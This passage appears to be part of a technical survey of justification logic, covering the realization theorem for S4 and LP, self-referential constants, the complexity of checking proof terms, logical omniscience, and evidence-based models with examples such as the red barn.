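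Novak's program shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Her dissertation implements the algorithm for a version of S4 with extra boxes for what each of several people knows, and one of her tests is the puzzle of the three wise men. A king has three red hats and two white ones, and puts one on each man's head. Each man can see the other two hats but not his own. The first man says that he does not know the colour of his hat, the second says the same, and the third then announces that he knows his. From four premises, the program derived that the third hat is red, with this term, in LP notation:

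e·((d·((d·((d·!x)·!y))·!z))·!w)

Here x, y, z and w are the reasons for the four premises: x for what the first two men can see, y for there being at least one red hat, z for the first man not knowing, and w for the second man not knowing. The constant d joins two reasons into a reason for a conjunction, and e abbreviates the argument from all four premises to the conclusion.

Another of her puzzles, the muddy children puzzle, shows what can go wrong with premises that look reasonable. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead except its own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if they are muddy themselves. In a natural formal version, it is common knowledge that at least one child is muddy, that each child knows which of the others are muddy, and that no child knows whether it is muddy itself.

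These premises contradict each other, even with two children. If the second child were clean, the first would see this and know that it was muddy itself. The first child does not know, so the second must be muddy. But the second child can work this out too, so it knows its own state, contrary to the premises. The mistake is to treat what the children know at different times as if they knew it all at once, and Novak fixed it by attaching a time to each statement about knowledge. She also ran the program on the contradictory version with five children, to measure the size of the result, and it produced a realization as usual, so a term can be correct in every step even when its premises cannot all be true.

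### One theorem, many reasons

A modal theorem can have several realizations. Let S stand for "the scan has a stamp reading OVERDUE", and suppose we have reasons for the dates, the stamp, and a rule that leads from each of them to O. S4 proves □D ∧ □(D → O) ∧ □S ∧ □(S → O) → □O, and LP proves both of these:

- x:D ∧ y:(D → O) ∧ z:S ∧ w:(S → O) → (y·x):O
- x:D ∧ y:(D → O) ∧ z:S ∧ w:(S → O) → (w·z):O

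The term the algorithm returns depends on the proof it is given. If a clerk judged the invoice by its stamp but we give the algorithm a proof that uses the dates, it will return y·x, which is a good reason but not the clerk's. The realization theorem guarantees that a reason exists, but it doesn't show how anyone reached the conclusion. Reasons that a language model supplies after the fact likewise don't show how it reached its conclusion.

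Gass and Studer (2019) point out in *Self-referentiality in Justification Logic* that the algorithm's reason may not be the simplest one either. For □(A ∧ B) → □A, one constant is enough, because if c justifies (A ∧ B) → A, then x:(A ∧ B) → (c·x):A. Novak's program returned a term with three constants and an unnecessary checking operation, because it followed each step of the sequent proof.

### Constants that justify formulas about themselves

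Some theorems of S4 can be realized only with constants that occur inside the formulas they justify. One such theorem is ¬□(R ∧ ¬□R), which the Moore example realizes, where R again stands for "it will rain". To prove it in S4, suppose □(R ∧ ¬□R). Since R follows from R ∧ ¬□R, we get □R. But factivity gives R ∧ ¬□R, and therefore ¬□R, which contradicts □R.

To realize this theorem, we use a variable x for the outer box, which is negative, and look for a term t for the inner box, which is positive. Let c be a constant for the axiom (R ∧ ¬t:R) → R. From x:(R ∧ ¬t:R), application gives (c·x):R, and factivity gives ¬t:R. These contradict each other if t is c·x. So c has to justify (R ∧ ¬(c·x):R) → R, a formula that contains c.

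In the general algorithm, this happens when a term replaces a placeholder. While the algorithm computes the term for a box, the box's placeholder u can occur in the formulas that the new constants justify. When the algorithm then replaces u with the finished term, some of those constants end up inside the formulas they justify.

No realization algorithm can avoid this. Kuznets found theorems of S4 for which every realization needs a self-referential constant specification, and he found others for the related modal logics T, D4 and K4. His dissertation, *Complexity Issues in Justification Logic* (2008), bases the argument for S4 on the theorem ◇(p → □p), where ◇ abbreviates ¬□¬. This theorem is another form of Moore's theorem, because ¬(p → □p) is equivalent to p ∧ ¬□p in classical logic.

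Junhua Yu then asked which theorems need self-reference, and traced the need to loops among families of boxes. The right box rule that introduces a box from one family may have boxes from another family in the line above it, and following these links may lead back to the first family. Yu proved that every S4 theorem that needs self-reference has such a loop in its sequent proofs, and he conjectured the converse. Gass and Studer gave a counterexample. According to a notice now attached to their paper, the paper contains several mistakes, but the counterexample is valid.

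Self-reference of this kind is impossible for ordinary proofs in arithmetic. Under the standard coding, a proof's number is larger than any number mentioned in the proof, so no proof can contain a statement about its own number. An arithmetical translation of a self-referential constant therefore has to use one of the less usual versions of Prf that Artemov's conditions allow.

According to Gass and Studer, Kuznets sees nothing wrong with such constants if we think of justifications as patterns of reasoning. On that view, c in the Moore example stands for the pattern "a conjunction implies its first part", which holds for every conjunction, including one that mentions c. A checking program can also handle self-reference, since c:A is a finite string that the program looks up in a list. But self-reference means we cannot always build the list from the bottom up, with each constant justifying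 only formulas that contain earlier ones.

### How large the terms become

Artemov's original algorithm can produce terms exponentially larger than the cut-free proof because of how it handles the right box rule. Each time the proof uses this rule, the algorithm internalizes the whole derivation it has built so far, which replaces most lines with three new ones. If a proof uses the rule many times in a row, the derivation roughly triples each time.

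*Making knowledge explicit* (Brezhnev and Kuznets, 2006) removed this growth. As Novak explains, its algorithm stores a term for the whole translated sequent at each stage. That term already represents the earlier derivation, so the algorithm does not have to internalize the derivation again when it reaches a right box rule. Adding a checking operation takes two extra lines. The resulting terms grow at most quadratically with the size of the cut-free proof, so doubling the proof makes them at most about four times as long.

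The full LP derivation can still be much longer than the terms, because its formulas repeat them many times. Under Brezhnev and Kuznets's bound, the total length of the formulas can grow with the sixth power of the original proof's length. In one of Novak's tests, on a formula that leads from one box to twelve nested ones, the growth was between quadratic and cubic. Her program turned an eight-line sequent proof of a theorem equivalent to the Moore example into a 48-line LP derivation, even after collapsing some of the routine steps.

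These bounds start from a finished cut-free proof and exclude the work of finding one, for which Novak used an existing automatic prover. This matters for checking a stated argument, because if the argument comes without a proof and a program has to search for one, the term describes the program's argument rather than the stated one.

### Other proofs of the theorem

Later researchers have made the algorithm more flexible. One difficulty is that two branches of a proof may suggest different terms for the same box, possibly deep inside a formula. In *Realizations and LP*, Fitting (2007) developed a general way to combine two realizations of one formula, and a way to replace part of a formula with an equivalent part while adjusting the terms around it.

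His *Quasi-Realization* goes further and postpones the merging. The algorithm first collects all the candidates. For □A ∨ □B → □(A ∨ B), it finds two, with different terms t and u on the right:

- (x:A ∨ y:B) → t:(A ∨ B)
- (x:A ∨ y:B) → u:(A ∨ B)

LP may not prove either formula alone, but it proves that at least one of them holds. A second algorithm then merges the two into (x:A ∨ y:B) → (c·t + c·u):(A ∨ B), where c justifies (A ∨ B) → (A ∨ B). Only the collecting stage depends on the details of S4, so the merging stage can be used unchanged for other modal logics. Fitting has published an implementation in Prolog.

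Fitting also proved the realization theorem without an algorithm, using possible-world models, in which □F is true at a world if F is true at every world accessible from it. In outline, he supposes that no choice of terms turns the modal formula into a theorem of LP, then constructs a model in which the modal formula is false, so S4 could not have proved it. This shows that suitable terms exist but gives no method for finding them.

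Non-constructive arguments of this kind are less useful in practice but apply to more logics. Fitting used them to show that infinitely many modal logics have a matching justification logic, and he notes that nobody knows whether a constructive proof of that result is possible.

Recent work has extended both approaches to harder cases. Shamkanov's *A realization theorem for the modal logic of transitive closure K+* (2024) proves a normal realization theorem for a logic with two boxes, where the second box covers everything reachable by following the first any number of times. It uses sequent proofs with infinite branches that eventually repeat. A closely related logic deals with common knowledge, which means that everyone knows A, everyone knows that everyone knows A, and so on. This logic has a candidate justification logic, but whether a realization theorem connects the two is still open.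 Novak could handle her puzzles because she used a stronger notion of common knowledge with simpler rules.

Marin, Padhiar and Shillito (2026), in *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically*, applied the method of models to the intuitionistic modal logic IK. In classical logic, "possibly A" means the same as "not necessarily not A", so terms for the box ("necessarily") are enough. Intuitionistic logic does not allow that definition, so the diamond ("possibly") needs its own terms, which can be read as situations in which A is true. A realization procedure based on sequent proofs already existed for IK. The new proof shows the connection through models without constructing terms, so anyone who needs a term for a program to check still has to use the older procedure.

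## How hard is it to check a proof term?

The realization algorithm can produce long terms, as Novak's tests showed. A long term can still be a useful reason if a machine can check it without repeating the search that produced it. How much work the machine has to do depends on which of three tasks we give it:

- Decide whether a formula F is a theorem, with no term to help.
- Decide whether a given term t justifies F, that is, whether t:F is a theorem.
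- Rebuild a proof of F from t.

### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. We need four classes:

- P: an algorithm can find the answer in polynomial time.
- NP: every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as a completed grid shows that a sudoku has a solution.
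- coNP: every "no" has such a certificate.
- PSPACE: an algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers think that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that leaves P versus NP open. Lance Fortnow still called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity.

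### Deciding whether a formula is a theorem

Deciding whether a formula F is a theorem of classical propositional logic is coNP-complete. One truth assignment that makes F false shows that F is not a theorem. Richard Ladner showed in 1977 that the same task is PSPACE-complete for S4.

LP falls between the two. In 2000 Kuznets placed it in Πᵖ₂, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP and coNP by alternating "there is" with "for every". A "yes" in NP means that some certificate passes a quick check, while a "yes" in Πᵖ₂ means that for every u there is a v such that the pair passes a quick check. For LP, u is an attempt to make F false, and v shows why the attempt fails. Showing this may take a derivation about the terms in F.

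Milnikel proved the matching lower bound in *Derivability in the Logic of Proofs is Πp2-complete* (2005), so LP is as hard as any problem in that class. Both results depend on the constant specification. Kuznets assumed that each constant justifies all instances of certain axiom patterns. Milnikel also assumed that every axiom has a constant and that no constant justifies more than one pattern. Buss and Kuznets gave a uniform proof of the lower bound in *Lower Complexity Bounds in Justification Logic* (2012), covering LP and several weaker justification logics, including J, which lacks factivity and the general checking axiom. According to *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic* (2015), J stays in the same class even when we add statements about how probable a formula is.

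LP does not provide a shortcut for S4. We would first have to replace the boxes in an S4 formula with suitable terms, and Buss and Kuznets point out in *NP-completeness of rLP* that these terms may be exponentially longer than the formula.

### A calculus for terms

If we already have a term, the task changes. Nikolai Krupski found a separate calculus that derives exactly the statements t:F that LP proves. Buss and Kuznets, in *The NP-Completeness of Reflected Fragments of Justification Logics* (2009), set it out with one kind of axiom and three kinds of rule:

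- Start with c:A for any pair (c, A) in the constant specification.
- From s:(F → G) and t:F, infer (s·t):G.
- From s:F, infer (s+t):F and (t+s):F.
- From t:F, infer !t:(t:F).

In an ordinary derivation, modus ponens can derive G from F and F → G for any formula F, and nothing in G indicates which F to try. In Krupski's calculus, every rule makes the term longer, so a derivation of t:F can only pass through parts of t, and we never have to invent an intermediate term. To check (d·e)·h, for example, we find what d, e and h justify, then what d·e justifies, then what the whole term justifies.

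Krupski used the calculus to show that checking t:F is in NP whenever constants justify whole axiom patterns. Kuznets found constant specifications that don't meet this condition and for which no algorithm can decide which statements t:F are theorems.

### One check by hand

Take the term (c₂·(c₁·s))·t, where s and t are terms whose conclusions we already know. The constants justify two patterns from classical logic:

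- c₁ justifies X → (Y → X).
- c₂ justifies (X → (Y → Z)) → ((X → Y) → (X → Z)).

X, Y and Z stand for any formulas. To apply one pattern to another, we look for the most general way to fill in the letters so that the "if" part of the first matches the second. This is called unification. Before each use we rename the letters, so that an X in one pattern is unrelated to an X in another.

1. Let s justify a formula S. In c₁·s, the "if" part of c₁'s pattern has to match S, so X is S. The result is Y → S, with Y still open.
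2. In c₂·(c₁·s), the "if" part of c₂'s pattern is X → (Y → Z), which has to match the result of step 1. So S must itself be an implication, Y → Z, and the open letter from step 1 becomes X. The result is (X → Y) → (X → Z).
3. Let t justify T. In the whole term, T has to match X → Y. The result is X → Z.

The term therefore justifies A → C if t justifies A → B and s justifies B → C for the same B, and it justifies nothing else. Buss and Kuznets abbreviate this term, which chains two implications, as syl(t, s).

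Now let t be a constant for the pattern X ∧ Y → X and s a constant for X → X ∨ Y. The term then justifies every formula of the form X ∧ Y → X ∨ Z, such as A ∧ B → A ∨ O. If someone offers the same term as a reason for A ∧ B → B ∨ O, the check fails. That formula is also true in every case, but it needs an argument through B, and the term contains one through A. The second task is thus stricter than the first, because a wrong reason fails the check even when the conclusion is true.

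Unification is fast. *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) uses an algorithm that runs in quadratic time if it stores repeated parts of a formula only once.

### Why sums make the checker guess

Suppose the constants a₁ and a₂ justify the patterns X ∧ Y → X and X ∧ Y → Y. The sum a₁ + a₂ justifies both, so it lets us infer either half of a conjunction without recording which half we want. If we use it k times in a row, we can reach any of 2ᵏ parts of a nested conjunction. Buss and Kuznets build a term that does this with only 8k + 5 symbols. For k = 20, the term has 165 symbols and can reach more than a million parts.

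If the part appears in the conclusion, the checker can find there which one the writer meant. Checking is hard when the writer chooses some parts and uses them in the argument, but they don't appear in the conclusion. Buss and Kuznets constructed terms of this kind for the vertex cover problem to prove that checking t:F is NP-complete. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them, and the problem is to decide whether some set of at most L vertices touches every edge.

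Take a square with corners 1 to 4, and give each corner i a letter pᵢ. Two formulas describe the square:

- F_V is (p₁ ∧ p₂) ∧ (p₃ ∧ p₄), with one letter for each corner.
- F_G is ((p₁ ∨ p₂) ∧ (p₂ ∨ p₃)) ∧ ((p₃ ∨ p₄) ∧ (p₁ ∨ p₄)), with one "or" for each side.

The implication F_V → F_G is a theorem for any graph, because if all the letters are true, every "or" is true. Buss and Kuznets write a term for one particular proof of it. That proof derives F_C, a conjunction of just two letters, from F_V, and then derives F_G from F_C alone. It chains the two implications, as in the check by hand, so F_C disappears from the conclusion.

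The term uses sums to pick the letters, so it fixes how many there are but not which ones. It justifies F_V → F_G exactly when some two corners together touch all four sides. Corners 1 and 3 do, so the check should succeed. The corresponding term for one corner does not justify the formula, since no single corner touches every side. The construction works for any graph once the numbers of vertices and edges are padded to powers of two, and the term's size stays polynomial in the size of the graph. A fast checker for all terms would therefore give a fast algorithm for vertex cover.

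Like Milnikel's proof, this one assumes that every axiom has a constant and that each constant justifies at most one pattern. Without the second condition, the term might fit another proof of F_V → F_G, and the check could succeed for a graph with no small cover. Under the same conditions, NP-completeness also holds for J and the other weaker justification logics.

The formula is easy to prove. For each side of the square, we can take the letter for its first corner from F_V and add the other letter with "or". A term that records those choices needs no sums and is quick to check. The other term is hard to check only because it leaves those choices out.

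### Which terms are quick to check

Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, identify two situations in which checking t:F takes only polynomial time.

If each constant justifies at most one axiom pattern and the term contains no sums, Krupski's method has nothing to guess, because it guesses only to choose a pattern for each constant and a side for each sum. It then runs deterministically, as in the check by hand. A constant that justifies several patterns would make guessing necessary again, because it works like a hidden sum. Every theorem still has a term without sums, provided every axiom has a constant.

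In the other case, the constant specification is a finite list of particular axioms instead of patterns, and sums don't make checking difficult. The checker starts from the constants and works out the set of formulas that each part of the term justifies. For a sum it merges two sets, and for !s it puts "s:" in front of every formula in the set for s. For s₁·s₂ it takes each formula F → G in the first set and keeps G if F is in the second. Each implication yields at most one result, so this step never produces more formulas than the first set contained. With patterns, each of k entries in one set might unify with each of l entries in the other, giving up to k·l results. Repeated multiplication can then make the sets exponentially large.

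A finite list is enough for any one proof, but no finite list is enough for all theorems. Artemov and Kuznets therefore send the list along with the term. For the derivation of A → A given earlier, with D, E and H for the three axioms it uses, the full statement is:

d:D ∧ e:E ∧ h:H → ((d·e)·h):(A → A)

Every theorem has a statement of this form, and a program can check it in polynomial time.

Another reason the list has to come with the term is that the string (d·e)·h has no meaning until we know what d, e and h justify. If that information is in an infinite list elsewhere, the length of the term no longer measures how much information the reason contains, and a polynomial bound in that length means little. The alternative is to agree in advance on a table with one pattern per constant, which a program can consult quickly. The sender can then leave out the list but has to avoid sums.

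### Two tests for logical omniscience

Artemov and Kuznets wanted these results for the problem of logical omniscience in the logic of knowledge. If □F means "the agent knows F", the laws of S4 imply that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Someone who knows the rules of chess would know whether White can always avoid losing, and someone who knows the product of two large primes would know the primes.

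Earlier remedies mostly restricted which facts an agent could know, often at the price of making it unable to reason at all. Artemov and Kuznets instead compare the length of the claim "F is known" with the work needed to prove F. They propose two tests:

- A system passes the weak test if, for every valid claim that F is known, F has a proof whose length is polynomial in the length of the claim.
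- It passes the strong test if an algorithm can construct a proof of F from the claim in polynomial time.

Modal logics such as S4 fail the weak test unless NP = coNP, and the strong test unless P = NP. The claim □F is only one symbol longer than F, so if S4 passed the weak test, every theorem F would have a proof polynomial in the length of F. That includes every theorem of classical propositional logic, so these proofs would serve as certificates and put a coNP-complete problem in NP. If S4 passed the strong test, we could decide whether F is a classical theorem by running the algorithm on □F and checking whether it returns a proof of F.

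In LP, the claim t:F is longer because it contains t. LP passes the strong test in both cases where checking is quick. If constants justify several patterns, or terms contain sums, Artemov and Kuznets show only that LP passes the weak test, in which the record of the checker's guesses becomes part of the proof.

Their definition of "proof" covers anything that a program can verify in polynomial time, so t:F counts as a proof of F by itself when it is quick to check. But we can also recover an ordinary derivation, which is the third of the tasks above. Each rule of Krupski's calculus corresponds to an LP axiom followed by one or two uses of modus ponens, and factivity then leads from t:F to F. Artemov and Kuznets (2014) find that, in a related system, the same conversion at most triples the number of formulas.

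Passing the tests doesn't help someone who has F but no proof term for it. According to the 2014 paper, merely stating Fermat's Last Theorem did not help anyone know that it was true. But for the Four Color Theorem, Coq produced a λ-term that another computer can verify independently, though a human reader probably could not.

### How much a reason has to record

The same paper asks how much we must add to a bare box before a system passes. It describes a series of logics in which the claim "F is known" contains more and more information. Applied to the derivation of A → A, which uses three axioms and modus ponens twice, the claims look like this:

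| Claim | What it records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| □(A → A) | that a proof exists | fails both tests unless NP = coNP |
| □₅(A → A) | the number of steps | passes the weak test if we measure a proof by its number of formulas |
| [(•·•)·•](A → A) | how the steps fit together | passes the weak test even if we measure a proof by its total length |
| ((d·e)·h):(A → A) | how the steps fit together and which axiom pattern each one uses | passes the strong test |

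In the second row, the index 5 has to count as five symbols, since otherwise a short numeral could stand for an enormous proof. In the third row, each dot stands for an axiom, but the checker has to guess which one. The last row is for LP without sums and with one pattern per constant.

A reason is quick to check when it records its choices and names its axioms, and anyone designing a format for an AI system's reasons could apply this directly. If a step cites only "one of these rules", the checker has to find out which, and many such steps can combine into a search as hard as vertex cover. Naming the rule makes the reason slightly longer but removes the search. Checking is quick relative to the length of the reason, so a very long one can still take a long time to check.

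### Terms that rest on premises

These results concern statements t:F that LP proves outright. They don't cover the invoice term (((r·x)·y)·u), which justifies O only if r, x, y and u justify the four premises. Artemov and Kuznets leave reasoning from assumptions to future work.

The method for finite lists still works if we add the premises to the list alongside the constants. For the invoice term, the checker works out what r·x justifies, then (r·x)·y, and then the whole term, which justifies O. Each step is an instance of LP's application axiom, so when the method accepts a term, LP proves from the premises that the term justifies the conclusion.

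The converse can fail when the premises contradict each other. If x is a reason for A and y is a reason for ¬A, factivity gives both A and ¬A, and anything follows from a contradiction. LP therefore proves x:A ∧ y:¬A → t:F for every term t and every formula F, even if t has nothing to do with F. Krupski's rules accept t only if its own parts lead to F. Running those rules on the term is therefore a better test of a stated reason than checking whether LP proves the implication.

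## Does the link to modal logic survive when reasons are not proofs?

In LP, two documents that contradict each other would justify every formula, because factivity makes any formula with a reason true. This is harmless when the reasons are proofs in a consistent system, since such proofs never contradict each other. But people's reasons are rarely proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that Abraham Lincoln was tall and, when asked how they know, mentions books and photographs. Justification logic keeps the formula t:F for such cases and reads it as "t is a reason for F", where t may be testimony, a perception or a document.

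### Reasons for things that are false

Suppose a supplier's web page gives the payment period as 30 days, but the contract, which takes priority, allows 60. Let y be the web page and B the sentence "payment is due within 30 days". A clerk who relied on the page had a reason for B, so y:B is true although B is false. Factivity, y:B → B, rules this out. If we kept factivity, we would have to find out whether B is true before counting the page as a reason for B, which would make the page useless as evidence.

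Logicians therefore drop the axiom. If they also drop the checking axiom, they are left with the logic J, which consists of classical logic, the application and sum axioms, and a rule for constants. The invoice term (((r·x)·y)·u) needs only application, so J proves that it is a reason for O whenever r, x, y and u are reasons for the four premises. Unlike LP, J does not let us infer from this that O is true.

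The logic JD is a compromise that replaces factivity with the special case t:⊥ → ⊥, meaning that nothing is a reason for a contradiction. In JD, the web page and the contract therefore cannot both be reasons for what they state. Since B → (¬B → ⊥) is a tautology, some term c built from constants justifies it. If the web page y is a reason for B and the contract z is a reason for ¬B, application gives ((c·y)·z):⊥, which JD rules out. J allows both reasons, which suits a file of real documents better, though it does not help anyone decide which document to believe.

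### The modal partners of the weaker logics

The realization theorem still holds for these logics. According to Artemov and Kuznets, Vladimir Brezhnev proved in 2000 that each of the first five logics in the table matches a modal logic the way LP matches S4. All six include application and sum.

| Justification logic | Further axioms | Modal partner |
|---|---|---|
| J | none | K |
| JD | t:⊥ → ⊥ | D |
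| JT | t:F → F | T |
| J4 | t:F → !t:(t:F) | K4 |
| JD4 | t:⊥ → ⊥ and t:F → !t:(t:F) | D4 |
| LP | t:F → F and t:F → !t:(t:F) | S4 |

K is the weakest of these modal logics. It has only the axiom □(F → G) → (□F → □G) and the rule of necessitation, and the others add the modal versions of the axioms in the table. As with LP, the theorem requires a constant for every axiom. The logics without the checking axiom also need a stronger rule for constants. In K, necessitation lets us derive □A, □□A and so on from an axiom A, and each of those boxes needs a term. The stronger rule therefore provides c:A, !c:(c:A), !!c:(!c:(c:A)) and every longer formula in this series.

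J and JD are simpler than LP in one respect. Kuznets proved that the theorems of their modal counterparts, K and D, never need self-referential constants.

However, *Standard Gödel modal logics are not realized by Gödel justification logics* (2019) shows that the link fails for certain logics with more than two truth values. Gödel logic gives sentences degrees of truth from 0 to 1, and double negation raises every nonzero degree to 1. Its modal version proves ¬¬□p → □¬¬p. Realizing this formula requires terms t and s that make ¬¬t:p → s:¬¬p a theorem. For justification logics without factivity, the paper constructs a model in which every formula t:F has the same degree between 0 and 1, say 0.5, unless the logic proves both F and t:F. In that model, ¬¬t:p has degree 1 and s:¬¬p has degree 0.5 for any choice of terms, so the implication is not fully true. The systems in the table are all classical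 and avoid this problem.

### What arithmetic no longer settles

Every theorem of J, JD, JT and J4 is also a theorem of LP, so it remains true when the terms stand for proofs in arithmetic. Under that reading, a program can also decide whether a given t is a proof of a given F. But the logic has no comparable procedure for deciding whether a web page supports the sentence B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justification logic does not analyze what it means for t to justify F, and only gives axioms for the relation.

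In some later justification logics, the terms cannot be read as proofs. One such logic adds an operation "?" with the axiom ¬t:F → ?t:(¬t:F), so that whenever t does not justify F, ?t is a reason to believe that it does not. An ordinary proof checker can confirm that t does not prove F when it is given both. But ?t depends only on t, so it would have to be a single proof of infinitely many statements, one for each formula that t does not prove, and no formal proof can do that. The logic with "?" still has a corresponding modal logic and a realization theorem, so the link to modal logic does not depend on the terms being proofs.

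### Evidence functions

Without arithmetic, logicians need another account of when t:F is true. A. Mkrtychev introduced the central idea in 1997, and Fitting combined it with possible worlds in 2005. A Fitting model has a set of worlds, a relation specifying which worlds are accessible from which, and a list of the atomic sentences true at each world. It also has an evidence function E, which assigns to each term t and formula F the set of worlds where t counts as evidence for F. The encyclopedia compares such evidence to evidence that a court admits, which the jury should consider but which may turn out to be misleading.

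The formula t:F is true at a world w if and only if:

- w is in E(t, F), and
- F is true at every world accessible from w.

The second condition is the usual definition of belief in modal logic, where someone believes whatever is true in all the situations they consider possible. So t:F can fail because the person does not believe F or because t is not evidence for F.

For J, the evidence function has to satisfy three closure conditions:

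- If s is evidence for F → G at a world and t is evidence for F there, then s·t is evidence for G there.
- If s or t is evidence for F at a world, then so is s+t.
- If the constant specification pairs c with A, then c is evidence for A at every world.

Here is a model of the clerk and the web page. At world 1, the actual world, the payment period is 60 days and B is false. At world 2, it is 30 days and B is true. Only world 2 is accessible from either world, because the clerk does not consider a longer period possible. We stipulate that y is evidence for B at both worlds, and otherwise add only what the closure conditions require. Then y:B is true at world 1 although B is false there, so factivity fails. Factivity would hold if every world were accessible from itself, as Fitting models for JT and LP require.

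The closure conditions require certain terms to count as evidence but never prevent a term from counting. We could stipulate that y is evidence for every formula at both worlds, and all three conditions would still hold. The web page would then also be evidence that the invoice is dated 3 March, and anyone who believed that the invoice had that date would believe it for the reason y. Only the person who builds the model can prevent this, by choosing a different evidence function.

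Possible worlds aren't necessary for proving which formulas are theorems. The logics in the table are also complete for models with a single world, because the evidence function can encode everything that the other worlds contribute. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (Artemov, 2017) simplifies the models further to "basic models", which interpret each term as a set of formulas and make t:F true if F belongs to the set for t. Without closure conditions, t:F behaves like an atomic sentence with no logical connection to F.

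### Evidence as a set of worlds

*Subset models for justification logic* (Lehmann and Studer, 2019) interprets a term as a set of worlds, which is a more natural way to model a document than a set of formulas. We can think of these worlds as the ones the evidence leaves open. The formula t:F is true if F holds in all of them. The supplier's web page leaves open only worlds with a 30-day payment period, so it is a reason for B.

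In these models, factivity means that the actual world is always among the worlds a reason leaves open. A misleading document rules out the actual world. JD's axiom requires each term to leave open at least one normal world, meaning one that obeys classical logic. Adding two reasons together leaves open, at most, the worlds that both allow. The web page and the contract each allow many normal worlds but none in common, so the pair is allowed in J but not in JD.

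If all worlds were normal, a reason for one sentence would be a reason for every logically equivalent sentence, since equivalent sentences would be true in the same worlds. *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023) explains how impossible worlds prevent this. In an impossible world, a sentence and its negation may both be true, or neither may be, and equivalent sentences can differ in truth value. Impossible worlds also make application harder to define, because F → G and F may both be true there when G is not. Lehmann and Studer's first solution is a special constant c\* that leaves open only worlds closed under modus ponens. They define s·t as s + t + c\*. If s is a reason for F → G and t is a reason for F, every world this term leaves open makes both sentences true and is closed under modus ponens, so G is true there too.

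Lehmann and Studer prove soundness and completeness, so the set-of-worlds reading fits the axioms as well as the evidence function does. This reading also makes the stipulation easier to see, because whoever models a document has to read it, judge how far to trust it, and decide which worlds it leaves open.

### The red barn

Terms can distinguish two reasons for the same belief even when they carry no guarantee. The standard example comes from the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke. A driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road. The driver happens to look at a real one and believes it is a barn. Most people would say the driver does not know this, since a fake would have looked the same. But the barn is red, and none of the fakes are, so the driver does seem to know that it is a red barn. Any red barn is a barn, so the driver appears to know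 something while failing to know an obvious consequence of it.

In modal logic, with □ for belief, we write the story's beliefs as □Barn, □(Barn ∧ Red) and □((Barn ∧ Red) → Barn). The last two beliefs are supposed to be knowledge and the first is not, although it follows from them. The principle that knowledge extends to known consequences therefore seems to fail.

In justification logic, let u be the barn-like look of the object, v the look of a red barn, and a a constant for the logical axiom:

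1. u:Barn (assumption)
2. v:(Barn ∧ Red) (assumption)
3. a:((Barn ∧ Red) → Barn) (constant specification)
4. v:(Barn ∧ Red) → (a·v):Barn (application axiom and line 3)
5. (a·v):Barn (modus ponens, lines 2 and 4)

Line 5 has a different term from line 1. The reason a·v gives the driver knowledge that there is a barn, while the reason u gives only belief. So knowledge does extend to the consequence, as long as we keep track of the reason that produced it.

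Two boxes, one for knowledge and one for belief, would also keep the cases apart, as Artemov concedes for examples as simple as the red barn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Justification Logic* objects that the boxes would separate the cases by label, when the real difference lies in the reasons, and that there would be too few labels to track many unrelated reasons. The objection seems right for a system that cites hundreds of documents. Still, the derivation does not establish that v is a better reason than u. We know v is better because the story mentions that none of the fakes are red.

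### A true conclusion with a bad reason

Artemov thinks that an example Bertrand Russell published in 1912 does need terms. A man believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with B because he thinks the late Prime Minister was Mr. Balfour. It was in fact Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman, so the man's belief is true but is not knowledge. Artemov also gives a mathematical version, in which someone "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets the correct answer, 1/4.

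Let N be the sentence about the name, w the wrong reason and r the right one. Requiring factivity only of good reasons is not enough to separate them from bad ones. The right reason gives us r:N and r:N → N, so N is true. Classical logic then gives w:N → N, because anything implies a true sentence, so the wrong reason is factive too.

The encyclopedia's remedy is to remove the assumption r:N and check whether w:N → N still follows. It does not, so the factivity of w depended on r. A counterexample is a model with one world and no accessible worlds, where N is false and w, but not r, is evidence for N. Then r:N → N is true because r:N is false, but w:N → N is false because w:N is true and N is false.

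Artemov's own solution adds two sets of terms to a basic model, one for the justifications a person accepts and one for those that produce knowledge. Both sets include all the constants and are closed under application. A person believes F if some accepted term justifies F, and knows F if some term in both sets justifies it. In the Russell example, w is accepted and r is knowledge-producing. Only terms built from constants are in both sets, and these justify only logical truths. N is not a logical truth, so the man believes N without knowing it.

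Two boxes cannot reproduce this result directly. Suppose one means "there is an accepted reason" and the other means "there is a knowledge-producing reason". Both apply to N, but they do not show that the two reasons are different, so if we define knowledge as their combination, the man knows N.

Factivity does not distinguish the two reasons, because in Artemov's model w and r are both factive and justify exactly the same sentence. They differ only in the set that Artemov put them in, and he notes that such models do not analyze why a justification produces knowledge. For the invoice with the "OVERDUE" stamp, we could likewise mark the dates as a good reason and the stamp as a bad one. The logic would then carry that judgement through any number of steps, but a person would have to supply it. We would also need a faithfulness check to know which of the two reasons the AI system had accepted.

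### A reason for one sentence and not its paraphrase

Like LP, J does not prove x:P → x:(P ∧ P), and the model of the clerk shows why. At world 1, y:B is true. The clerk also believes B ∧ B, since it is true at the only accessible world. But y:(B ∧ B) is false, because we made y evidence only for B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ordinary modal logic deals with knowledge of propositions, "but justification terms justify sentences."

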